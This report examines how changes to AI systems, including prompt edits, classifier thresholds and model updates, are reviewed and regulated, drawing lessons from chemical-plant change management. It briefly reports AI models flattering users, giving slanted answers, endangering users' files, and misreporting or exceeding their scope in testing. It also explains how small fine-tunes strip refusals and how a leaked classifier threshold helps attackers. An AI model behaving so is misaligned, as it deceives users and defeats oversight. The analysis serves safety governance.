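In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, found that only Anthropic and xAI, among the companies it compared, published the system prompts of their main chat products. In April Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab to do so, although he has also quoted the base instructions for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, described Anthropic's openness as industry-leading.

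| Developer | What outsiders can read | What is missing or out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dated prompts for Claude's chat apps, back to Claude 3 | Other versions of the current prompts, the instructions for tools, and the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | A public collection of Grok's prompts | Any change after 18 November 2025, as of September 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's release notes and Codex's base instructions | ChatGPT's system prompt |
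| Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No prompts for their leading systems, as of late 2025 | The prompts and their history |

Anthropic's log is useful because outsiders can compare one version with the next. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes a site he built that compares them automatically every day. He found a long new section against reproducing lyrics in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, and connected it with a lawsuit by music publishers a few days earlier. He had to guess because the prompt doesn't include reasons, whereas a plant's change record would include the technical basis for the change.

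The automated summary on his site also lists the removal of some rules against encouraging dependence. The previous prompt told Claude not to thank users for reaching out or invite them to keep talking. For a lonely user, this change might matter more than the lyrics. Claude may still behave the same way, since Anthropic may have trained the habit into the model or moved the rules elsewhere.

Something similar had happened to the rules on Claude's ability to end abusive conversations. The published prompt no longer mentioned this ability, so a reader would naturally conclude that Anthropic had dropped it. When Willison asked Claude, it described the rules in detail and said they came from one of several blocks the software adds after the core prompt. A chatbot's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that there is more than one version. For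 current models, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. Anthropic says so openly, but someone who has web search turned on can't look up the instructions behind an answer.

The log also does not cover every product. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, the company did so because its newest models work better with fewer instructions. Outsiders know about the change because an employee talked about it, but they have no official before-and-after text to compare.

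### The lines missing from Grok's history

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after someone had changed one without authorisation. When it explained the July failure two months later, it blamed an instruction to "tell it like it is". Willison noticed that this line did not appear anywhere in the published history. He thought xAI's manual way of publishing was clearly inadequate, and suggested that the collection should update automatically whenever the company deployed a new prompt.

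An automatic link would publish an unauthorised edit within minutes, with a timestamp, and would not depend on an employee remembering. Manual publishing tends to lapse. By September 2026, SpaceXAI's collection of prompts on GitHub had gone about ten months without an update, while the company had updated several of its other projects that summer. It is hard to believe that nobody had edited Grok's prompts in all that time.

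Still, the link that Willison proposed might not have caught the July change. According to xAI's explanation, nobody deployed a new prompt on 7 July; a software update brought back the retired instructions. The published file could have matched the approved prompt and still omitted instructions that Grok was following, just as a plant drawing becomes out of date when somebody reconnects an old pipe. If xAI had retired the lines before May, the published history would never have included them.

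xAI did publish deliberate edits. About a week after the failure, Willison (2025) linked to its changes to Grok 4's prompt, including one to stop the model from giving its surname as Hitler.

A better system would run a few standard test posts through the service each time the company released any part of it, including the code, and publish the complete text that reached the model. Real users' posts would stay private. The eleven extra lines would have appeared in the public record on the night of 7 July, at about the time they took effect, and a program like Willison's could have flagged them by morning.

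### What a developer should keep back

Companies have reasons not to publish their full system prompts. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* calls system prompts the "secret sauce" of a chatbot, and a competitor could copy a good one. Publishing a line that blocks a newly discovered trick would also reveal the trick. But secrecy protects prompts poorly, because users often get chatbots to repeat them, as they did with Grok in February 2025. A developer could withhold only the few lines that describe live attacks, mark the gap and fill it in later.

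The case for secrecy is much stronger for classifiers. An attacker with a copy of the classifier and its threshold could privately test thousands of rewordings and send only the one with the lowest score. Otherwise, the attacker has to try each wording on the live service, where the developer can notice the attempts and close the account. People could learn when to try even from a public notice that the developer had loosened a filter for questions about poisons.

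The PSM standard requires chemical companies to give information to the people whose work or safety depends on it, but not to publish their drawings. A developer could do the same with classifiers. The pharmacy needs to know that from Tuesday its chatbot will refuse more questions about overdoses, and whom to call if that causes trouble, but it doesn't need the threshold. An outside tester under a confidentiality agreement might also need the threshold and the test results.

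The public could still check that the record is honest. Each time a developer changed a classifier, it could publish the date and a fingerprint of the new settings, as it might for an approved prompt. The fingerprint would reveal that something had changed but not what. An auditor who later saw the full record could recompute the fingerprints to check whether anyone had rewritten it. The developer would have to mix a long random number into each fingerprint and keep that number for the auditor. Otherwise, an attacker could work out the threshold by fingerprinting every value from 0.01 to 0.99.

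## Laws, standards and company rules on changing AI systems

The AI rule closest to management of change applies to medical devices. In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a device, and again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrains a device's AI model every few months might therefore have to apply repeatedly. Since December 2022, federal law has let manufacturers avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make and how they will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

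### Approving a change before it exists

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. The agency issued a new edition in August 2025 with the same three parts:

- **The description of modifications** lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also covers how often updates will come, whether people or software will make them, and whether every device will get the same version. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
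- **The modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The manufacturer fixes the pass marks in advance. If a new version misses one because of the change itself, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release it.
- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what all of them would do together.

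These parts cover the technical basis and the effect on safety, the first two items in paragraph (l)(2). The protocol also covers informing and training users, for example through updated instructions or a version history. The manufacturer keeps the records for the expected life of the device, but at least two years. The FDA approves the plan, and the company approves each update under its own quality system. OSHA, by contrast, receives no paperwork about a chemical plant's changes.

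If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device it sells may be legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

### A worked plan for a patient monitor

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that uses an AI model to analyse readings such as blood pressure and oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. The FDA leaves the figures blank, but suppose the original model detects 95 per cent of emergencies and the plan allows the retrained model's rate to be up to two percentage points lower.

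| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model up to twice a year on new recordings from the same kinds of monitor, to reduce false alarms. Staff make the change, and every hospital gets the same version |
| Modification protocol | Test on patients whose data played no part in training. Release the update only if false alarms fall significantly and detection is at least 93 per cent, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Send hospitals the new figures |
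| Impact assessment | A missed emergency could kill a patient, whereas a false alarm distracts staff. Keep the previous version ready to restore |

Six months later, the retrained model gives 40 per cent fewer false alarms and detects 1,890 of 2,000 emergencies, or 94.5 per cent. The margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level is

1.96 × √(0.945 × 0.055 / 2,000) ≈ 0.010

or one point. The true rate is therefore probably at least 93.5 per cent, and the update passes. If the maker had tested only 500 emergencies and detected 473 of them, the measured rate would have been slightly higher, at 94.6 per cent, but the margin would have been two points. The true rate could then have been as low as 92.6 per cent, and the maker couldn't have released the update. Thin evidence counts against the change, which gives the manufacturer a reason to collect more.

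Suppose the next version detects 92.8 per cent. That is only 1.7 points worse than its predecessor, but it fails because the manufacturer in the FDA's example has to measure the loss against the original device, and that loss is 2.2 points. The agency recommends testing each new version against both the original and the latest version.

The FDA also gives examples of cases that a plan does not cover. In one, the retrained monitor can predict instability before it begins. The maker would need a new authorisation to offer this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings would also need a new authorisation if it made exactly the change it had planned but judged the result against a different reference standard.

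Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) suit medical devices that do a narrow job and make countable errors. A chatbot operator could write one for a classifier threshold, but could hardly write one for "make the assistant warmer", because nobody could say beforehand which behaviours to measure. Other countries may adopt these plans, since an international forum of device regulators has published principles for doing so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

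### Devices built on another company's model

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the parts of these devices that may change over time, including models, prompts and guardrails. The FDA is considering several ways to control these changes, from a note in the manufacturer's own records to authorisation beforehand. None of this is policy yet. The FDA's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period ended on 19 October.

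The hardest case is a medical device that runs on another company's AI model. The FDA asked how device makers should detect the developer's updates to the model. It also raised the idea of a voluntary, confidential file in which model developers would give the agency information that device makers could rely on. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the file might include commitments to give notice of updates. The FDA recognised that developers have little incentive to disclose this information. Hospitals and device makers could give them one by refusing to buy without a contract clause that requires notice of updates.

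The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch measures one frozen version on one group of patients, at a cost that can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring continues as the device changes. But monitoring finds a failure only after a patient has encountered it. The trade seems reasonable for software that summarises a routine visit, but much less reasonable for software that advises someone with chest pain to stay at home.

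FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* identifies a gap in the existing quality rule. After release, a design change triggers testing, but a generative device may get worse without any design change, for instance when its patients change. The blog also criticises the paper for not discussing how makers should set the requirements that pass marks depend on. That seems the more serious problem, because a company can't use monitoring to decide when to roll back if nobody has set a minimum acceptable performance.

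### The European Union's two tests

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models like the ones behind chatbots.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start are not substantial modifications. The FDA takes a similar approach. The provider's technical documentation must describe the changes made over the system's life.

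Even a one-sentence prompt edit could meet this definition. For example, someone might add a line telling an employer's recruitment software, which runs on a language model, to prefer applicants with no career gaps. The model might then mark down people who had taken parental leave. If the original assessment hadn't considered such an instruction, the edit could well be a substantial modification. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

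For general-purpose models, the main difficulty is deciding when someone who alters a model takes on the duties of its provider. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on this in July 2025. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission treats a business as a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach.

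Fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the computation used in the original training. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every word fragment. If a model with 7 billion weights learned from 2 trillion fragments, its training took about 8.4 × 10²² operations, a third of which is 2.8 × 10²². Fine-tuning it on 100 examples of 500 fragments each, repeated ten times, would take about 2.1 × 10¹⁶, less than a millionth of that third. Yet Guo and colleagues found that as few as 100 harmless examples could remove most of a model's refusals.

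The Commission had a sensible reason for setting the threshold high. A lower one would classify thousands of small firms as providers when they only adapt a model to answer customers. But computing power indicates how much a model might have learned, and is almost useless for detecting whether it has lost its safeguards. The underlying question about systemic risk is more useful for that than the compute threshold.

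Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that when the original developer trains a model further, the training is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model, so the developer's existing duties continue. For the most capable models, these include assessing and reducing systemic risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds something close to management of change. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. The code concentrates on severe dangers such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it is more likely to cover a change that weakens a weapons filter than one that makes the model flatter users.

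### California, New York and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, according to the National Law Review, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises this risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

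SB 53 leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" largely to developers. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is big enough to need a report. OSHA's paragraph (l) also lets a company write its own procedure, but it defines which changes are exempt. Under SB 53, a developer could choose a test based on new capabilities, and a model that stopped refusing harmful requests but gained no new capabilities might then never trigger a report.

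Mayer Brown (2025) lists the subjects the framework must cover, including internal governance, protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, and how the developer updates the framework. Anyone who materially changes a published framework must publish the new text and the reason for the change within 30 days. A chemical plant would have to settle its reason before making the change, but this is still one of the few places where AI law requires a written justification for a change.

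New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows much the same model after amendments and is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Faster reporting helps regulators learn what went wrong, but a reporting deadline does not require developers to review an edit before making it.

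The White House Accord might do more. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed it with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds protections against unintended access to systems. Minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state outlet's report on a White House announcement.

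Outsiders cannot know whether those standards will cover prompt edits until the companies publish them. The standards easily could, because auditors already test change controls in accounting software by picking a sample of changes and asking to see the request, test results and approval for each. For a chatbot, auditors would have to draw the sample from the log of what went live, because a sample of approval forms would miss any edit that was never reviewed.

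Sampling also misses rare events. If an operator made 400 prompt edits in a year and one bypassed review, an auditor who examined 25 would have about a 6 per cent chance of picking it. Checking the alarm that compares live prompts with approved ones would be better.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a certified organisation to control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes change management in its voluntary AI risk framework. Both leave organisations to decide the details of how they manage changes.

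| Rule | Does it reach a system-prompt edit? | Does it reach a classifier threshold? | Who learns of the change | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Yes, in a medical device, if the edit could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Same test, and a plan could approve a range in advance | Users, through labelling and updates | Kept for the device's expected life |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Yes, if unforeseen and it affects compliance or purpose | Same test | Users, through the instructions | Technical documentation |
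| EU code for the most capable models | Only if it undermines the case on severe risks | Likely for a filter against weapons help | The EU's AI Office | Updated model report |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, since the prompt is not part of the model | Probably not | The public, when a report is due | Published report and framework |
| White House Accord | Depends on the January standards | Depends on the January standards | Outside auditors | Not yet settled |

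None of the rules now in force requires an end date for a temporary change, such as an emergency line in a system prompt.

### When a vendor updates a model inside a plant

Paragraph (l) of the PSM standard may already apply to some AI systems. In early 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control equipment, let an AI system run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days without human intervention. If a plant covered by the standard installed a similar system, the employer would have to review the change as it would for any other new control system.

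A later update from the vendor should also count as a change, since OSHA's guidelines list program revisions as changes and new weights are hard to treat as a replacement in kind. The duty falls on the employer that runs the process. If the vendor updated the model over the internet without notice, the employer could break the rule without knowing about the change.

An update to a model that chooses a plant's settings can use up the margin that made the approved limits safe, even if every setting stays within them. Suppose a reactor's limits are 150 and 160°C, and its temperature varies around the chosen setting with a standard deviation of 1°C. The old model chose 154°C, so the reactor almost never exceeded 160°C. The new model chooses 159°C, which improves output, but the reactor is above 160°C about 16 per cent of the time.

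The reading is weaker for a model that only gives advice. An operator doesn't change the process by asking a general chatbot about a pump, and the developer doesn't change it by updating the chatbot. But if the plant's written procedure tells operators to follow the model's recommendations, the model has in effect become part of the procedure. Some tools fall between these cases because operators are free to ignore them but seldom do. The standard, which does not cover most factories, does not mention AI, so OSHA or a court would have to decide where to draw the line.

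A plant can avoid much of this uncertainty with a contract that requires a fixed model version and allows updates only during planned shutdowns. It can also enforce the temperature limit with a separate, conventional interlock that the model cannot alter.

Official guidance supports that separation. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint principles for using AI in industrial control systems. They advised operators to keep people in charge and build in ways to fail safely, and said language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, has long recommended against using AI to correct faults at all but its lowest safety level.

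US nuclear plants have their own rule on changes, section 50.59 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations. As revised in 1999, it lets a plant make a change without prior approval only if the change passes a list of tests. The plant has to write down its evaluation and periodically send the regulator a summary. One test is that the change must not create the possibility of a type of accident that the plant's safety report hasn't already considered. An engineer can show that a new pump passes this test, but would struggle to show the same for new weights in a model that controlled the reactor's cooling water. A plant using such a model would probably have to ask for approval each time the vendor updated it. The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles on AI in 2024, which cover managing AI systems throughout their life cycle.

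### The developers' own frameworks

The large AI developers publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and some of these cover changes after release.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to new frontier models and to incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. It also applies when OpenAI changes a model's release conditions so much that its earlier safety reports no longer fit. That last provision could cover a change to a classifier threshold. For example, if OpenAI had relied on a filter to stop a model from helping with biological weapons, loosening the filter would undermine the report. But the framework tracks only biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks. Nine days after publishing it, OpenAI began to release the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which fell outside all three categories.

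Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in May 2025, called for a full new assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective computing power in areas relevant to the risks or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The second trigger covered small changes that add up. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular public risk reports. Reports at fixed intervals also catch gradual change, but unlike a chemical plant's change review, they don't stop a particular change from going ahead.

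Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 is organised around safety cases, written arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. If a model has dangerous capabilities, a governance body reviews its safety case before general release, and the company may revise the case later in response to new attacks or threats. The framework emphasises changes in the outside world, but an edit by Google's own staff could also invalidate the case, so it would help to list the kinds of edit that require a new review.

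xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 includes a numerical limit on dishonesty. The company undertook to keep Grok's rate of dishonest answers on a benchmark called MASK below one in two. A fixed limit is easier to audit than a promise to be careful, but this one is very loose. It also applies to an average over many questions, which a single slanted instruction, like the one about Musk and Trump in February 2025, would hardly move.

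## Whether formal change review reduces failures

People who write these rules assume that reviewing changes prevents failures, but this is hard to test. All American plants covered by the PSM standard have had to review their changes since 1992, so there are no similar plants without the rule to compare them with. The available evidence comes from accidents at plants that had a review procedure, audits of how companies follow theirs, and surveys of software teams.

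### Williams Geismar, 2013

Two people died in an accident at the Williams chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana, even though staff had filled in the change forms. CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) traces the accident back twelve years.

Two reboilers heated one of the plant's distillation columns. They were large steel cylinders in which hot water ran through tubes surrounded by liquid propane. Tar in the water slowly clogged the tubes. Both reboilers originally ran at once, with only open pipe between them and the column, so the relief valves on top of the column protected the reboilers too. But cleaning a reboiler meant stopping the column.

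In 2000 managers approved $270,000 for valves on these reboilers and four other heat exchangers, so that one reboiler could run while the other was on standby. Fitters installed the valves early in 2001. Closing a reboiler's valves also cut it off from the relief valves. If it contained propane and somebody ran hot water through it, the liquid would expand with no outlet.

The plant shut down for the work on 4 January and restarted around 20 February. Williams opened the MOC form on 2 March and approved it on 6 April, after the new valves had been in use for weeks. The form went from desk to desk, and six departments ticked "yes", "no" or "n/a" on a checklist. They decided that nobody needed to lock the valves open, that the change needed no hazard analysis, and that the existing operating procedure was adequate. That procedure was a generic one from 1996, written for reboilers with the process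 fluid inside the tubes, but these had it outside the tubes. The CSB concluded that the reviewers had mostly considered paperwork and maintenance for the new valves, and not how the valves affected the rest of the process.

The pre-startup safety review took place on 1 February, a month before the management of change process began. Its form had 21 questions, and management approved it even though nobody had answered the ones about hazard analysis, operator training and relief valves.

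Williams later had several more chances to find the hazard, and people found it on two of them. The case is therefore not only an argument for doing reviews properly and on time.

- **2001:** A hazard analysis team considered what would happen if the valves were shut at the wrong time, and predicted only a minor upset.
- **2006:** The next team saw that the reboilers might lack protection and recommended locking open at least one valve on each. Staff marked this complete in January 2010, but they had locked open only the valve on the reboiler in use. They did no MOC for the lock.
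- **2008:** An outside engineer found the same hazard and emailed a Williams project engineer with two ways to fix it. Williams took no new action, because it expected the 2006 recommendation to deal with the problem.
- **2011:** A third team read in the records that both reboilers were protected, rated a dangerous overpressure "improbable" and asked for an updated drawing. The employee who updated it noticed that the list of locks covered only the reboiler in service, and added a note to the drawing to match.

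Nobody on the 2011 team checked the valves in the plant. Each review relied on the previous review's record, much as the managers at Torrance relied on an old variance.

By 13 June 2013, reboiler B had been on standby for 16 months. Workers had filled it with nitrogen, but propane had got in, possibly through a leaking valve, and there was no gauge to show it. That morning the water flow through reboiler A was dropping. An operations supervisor tried to see his manager, who was unavailable, then went back to the unit to investigate. There was no written procedure for the job. At 8:33 he probably opened the hot-water valves on reboiler B. About three minutes later it burst at more than twice its rated pressure, and the propane ignited. The supervisor and an operator died, and 167 people reported injuries, nearly all of them contractors working on an expansion. The plant stayed shut for 18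 months.

A competent review in 2001 would probably have prevented this, since reviewers routinely ask whether a pressure vessel can be cut off from its relief valve. The main problem later was that nobody made sure the remedy was in place. After the accident, Williams fitted a relief valve to each reboiler. The CSB cites industry figures in which a relief valve fails about once in 100 times and a valve locked by hand about once in ten. A deployment system that rejects unapproved prompts has a similar advantage over a policy telling staff not to publish them.

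Williams also began to review changes in a meeting instead of passing a folder around. One employee told the CSB that everybody now hears each answer, which may prompt another question. The CSB recommended that an expert from outside the site lead an assessment of the safety programme at least every three years.

### What auditors find

Similar weaknesses appear at sites that have not had an explosion. Tew, Waugh and colleagues (2014) give a candid account in *Keys to Avoid Making A Dog's Breakfast Out of Your MOC System*. Two of them worked for Irving Oil's refinery in New Brunswick, Canada, and two for a consultancy. The refinery generated about 500 change requests a quarter, which they call typical for its size. If each request had needed even a two-day what-if analysis, the refinery would have needed about 16 teams working full-time.

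A few experts had to review most requests, which led to a backlog and "rubber stamping". Some staff deliberately kept requests away from reviewers who might object, and some labelled a change an emergency to get it approved faster. Managers approved changes that reviewers had marked as intolerably risky. In other cases, people made the change first and then cancelled the request. Temporary changes stayed in place after their approval expired.

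Irving had replaced its paper forms with software in 2011, but the software let people skip steps, including the plan for dealing with the risks reviewers found. Tew and colleagues concluded that the old paper system had failed because of a lack of accountability and enforcement, not a lack of tools. They give no figures for how often any of this happened, so it is unclear how the refinery compares with others.

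Laughland heard a related complaint while auditing plants in Britain and abroad: staff found the procedures bureaucratic because every change needed signatures from several departments. He suspects that companies have added signatures partly to make up for the loss of experienced people. This may make matters worse, since extra signatures don't improve an inexperienced reviewer's judgment.

*OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs* (Barab, 2012) reports that management of change accounted for 9 per cent of OSHA's citations under the PSM standard at refineries and 5.5 per cent at other chemical plants. Equipment maintenance accounted for about a fifth at both. These figures are less informative than they seem, because inspectors worked from lists of questions and a change that nobody recorded is much harder to find than a corroded pipe. OSHA's examples from refineries include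 a new alarm setting, a bypass around a control valve and longer gaps between pipe inspections, all made without a management-of-change review. At least one refinery evidently didn't think a new alarm setting needed review.

None of these sources compares accident rates at plants that review changes well with rates at plants that review them badly. They show that what people do often differs from the written procedure. How much good change review reduces accidents is still a judgement, based mostly on individual cases.

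### The evidence from software

Software companies have better data, because they make far more changes and count the ones that fail. At many large companies, a change advisory board (CAB) from outside the team that wrote the software meets to approve or reject changes.

The best-known evidence against such boards is from DORA, a research programme on software delivery now run by Google. Its founders published their early results in the book *Accelerate* (2018), which drew on more than 23,000 survey responses. The surveys ran from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, and respondents described their own teams. Teams that needed outside approval released software less often, took longer to get changes to users and recovered more slowly from failures, while their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. The book concludes that outside approval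 "simply doesn't work to increase the stability of production systems", a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

In its 2019 report, DORA again found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for one way review could do harm, which DORA's *Streamlining change approval* describes. When approval is slow, teams save up changes and release them in large batches, which fail more often. If each edit has a 1 per cent chance of breaking something, a release of 50 has a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one bad edit, and staff have 50 edits to search through. If managers respond by adding another approval, the batches get larger still.

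Since then DORA has mostly studied other topics, particularly AI coding tools. Its 2023 report linked faster code review to better delivery. The 2024 report estimated that stability fell by 7.2 per cent for every 25 per cent increase in a team's use of AI, and suggested larger batches of changes as a reason. In the 2025 report, AI use was associated with faster delivery but still with more instability. The findings on approval boards all predate 2025 and concern ordinary software, most of it written by people.

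They also have the weaknesses of surveys. Respondents estimated their own failure rates, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up review boards. This kind of selection can make review look harmful even when it helps. Suppose risky changes fail 10 per cent of the time without review and 5 per cent with it, while simple changes fail 2 per cent of the time. If a company reviews only the risky changes, its reviewed changes will fail more often than its unreviewed ones, even though review halved the failure rate of the risky changes.

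The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, instead used financial firms' own records to study technology changes that a sample of them made in 2019. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that 1.6 per cent of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8 per cent of major changes and 1.5 per cent of emergency changes. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, changes caused 7.4 per cent of the incidents that affected customers, but 24 per cent of the severe ones.

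The FCA found that change advisory boards (CABs) approved more than 90 per cent of the major changes they saw, and that some had rejected nothing all year. The high approval rate, which critics often quote, is weak evidence that the boards don't work. If four major changes in 100 were bad, a perfect board would approve the other 96. The boards that rejected nothing are more worrying, though they may have improved some proposals before voting on them. The FCA's review also contains evidence in favour of formal governance. Regulation Tomorrow reports that firms with longer-established governance arrangements had more successful changes.

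Forrester's *The New Change Management* is consistent with both results. It found that effective change management was associated with much better availability (less time out of service), but that sending every change to a review board was not.

DORA recommends that a colleague on the team review each change, that automated tests run on all changes, and that teams release small changes often and monitor the results. It also recommends identifying high-risk changes early and giving them extra scrutiny. AI models can now do some of the checking. After the Claude Code memory bug got past its reviewers, Anthropic ran its automated review tool on the faulty code again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This result covers only one bug, which Anthropic already knew was there.

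DORA's approach accepts that some bad changes will reach users, and relies on the team to notice quickly and reverse them. That works when a website stops loading, but it works less well when the damage is permanent, as in a chemical explosion, or when the service seems fine and the team may not notice the fault.

### The AI incidents compared

The table applies the same questions to the AI incidents from earlier sections. "Passed" means the developer reviewed or tested the change and released it anyway.

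| Incident | What was lost | Review | Step most likely to have caught it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa, 2022–23 | Safe advice on eating disorders | Unclear, perhaps never triggered | Informing the psychologists | Fairly high, if the notice was plain |
| Grok, February 2025 | Candour about Musk and Trump | Bypassed, by xAI's account | Approval by a second person | High, unless the line was buried in a long update |
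| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Honesty towards users | Passed | Safety review of the thumbs-up reward | Medium, since managers overrode their testers |
| Grok, May 2025 | Relevance and accuracy | Bypassed | Approval enforced by software | High for a lone employee, low for an executive |
| Grok, July 2025 | Refusal to echo hatred | Probably never triggered in full | Pre-startup check of the complete prompt | High that it would show the extra lines, medium that staff would remove them |
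| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Protection of users' files | Passed, inside a normal release | Tracing every difference to an approved change | High |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Memory and coding quality | Passed, three times | Testing sessions left idle, for the memory bug only | Medium for the bug, low for the rest |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Honest reporting and staying within scope | Stopped the release | Regression test | Very high, since it worked |

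Requiring a second person's approval, the easiest part of the procedure, would have prevented the Grok episodes of February and perhaps May, but it would not have stopped the changes that passed review.

The table can't show how often review works because it includes only cases that became public. The first seven incidents became public because something went visibly wrong. The GPT-6.1 Astra case became public because OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the launch, as Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reports. Developers presumably stop other bad changes without telling anyone, and the table omits those as well as harmful changes that nobody noticed.

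### Gates, rollbacks and harm that can't be undone

Process-safety specialists want a formal review that stops every change until a qualified person approves it. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is their best evidence from AI, and the February and May Grok episodes show what can happen when such a review is missing or easy to bypass. The GPT-4o case weakens their argument because the update went through OpenAI's review.

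Supporters of fast detection and reversal can cite the Claude Code prompt line, which testing missed, and OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o. But the Claude Code memory bug lasted 15 days, and Tessa's new feature stayed in place for months.

The disagreement depends on how quickly the harm occurs and whether monitoring can detect it. As an invented example, suppose a company makes 100 changes a year, two of them bad, and each bad change harms ten people an hour until somebody reverses it. If that takes 16 hours, as it did with Grok in July 2025, the two changes harm 320 people. A review that stops half of the bad changes cuts this to 160. Monitoring that finds each one within an hour cuts it to 20, so money spent on monitoring prevents much more harm. But if monitoring can't detect the harm and it continues for 60 days, the total is 28,800, and only the review reduces it. Monitoring also doesn't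 help if all the harm happens in the first minute, as at Geismar.

This favours a third position, which is to require full review before a change only where the harm would be irreversible. The Amazon Q and GPT-6.1 Astra cases support it, since both involved agents that could do lasting damage. The Tessa case probably does too, since a relapse doesn't end when the chatbot goes offline. Rollback suits Grok's rude or slanted answers better, although the people they insulted might not consider it enough.

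The condition should be broader, though. A reversible change can do irreversible harm, as at Geismar, where anybody could have opened the valves. Changes that cause harm users won't report also need a review gate, because nobody will know to roll them back. The change to the classifier threshold in the earlier example is of this kind, although it takes only a minute to undo.

Somebody still has to decide which changes need full review. Irving's staff often put changes in the wrong category, so the wrong experts reviewed them, and product teams in a hurry would be tempted to do the same. A safer approach would be to have software sort changes by what they modify, such as the assembled prompt, a classifier or an agent's permissions, and to let the proposer raise the level of review but not lower it.
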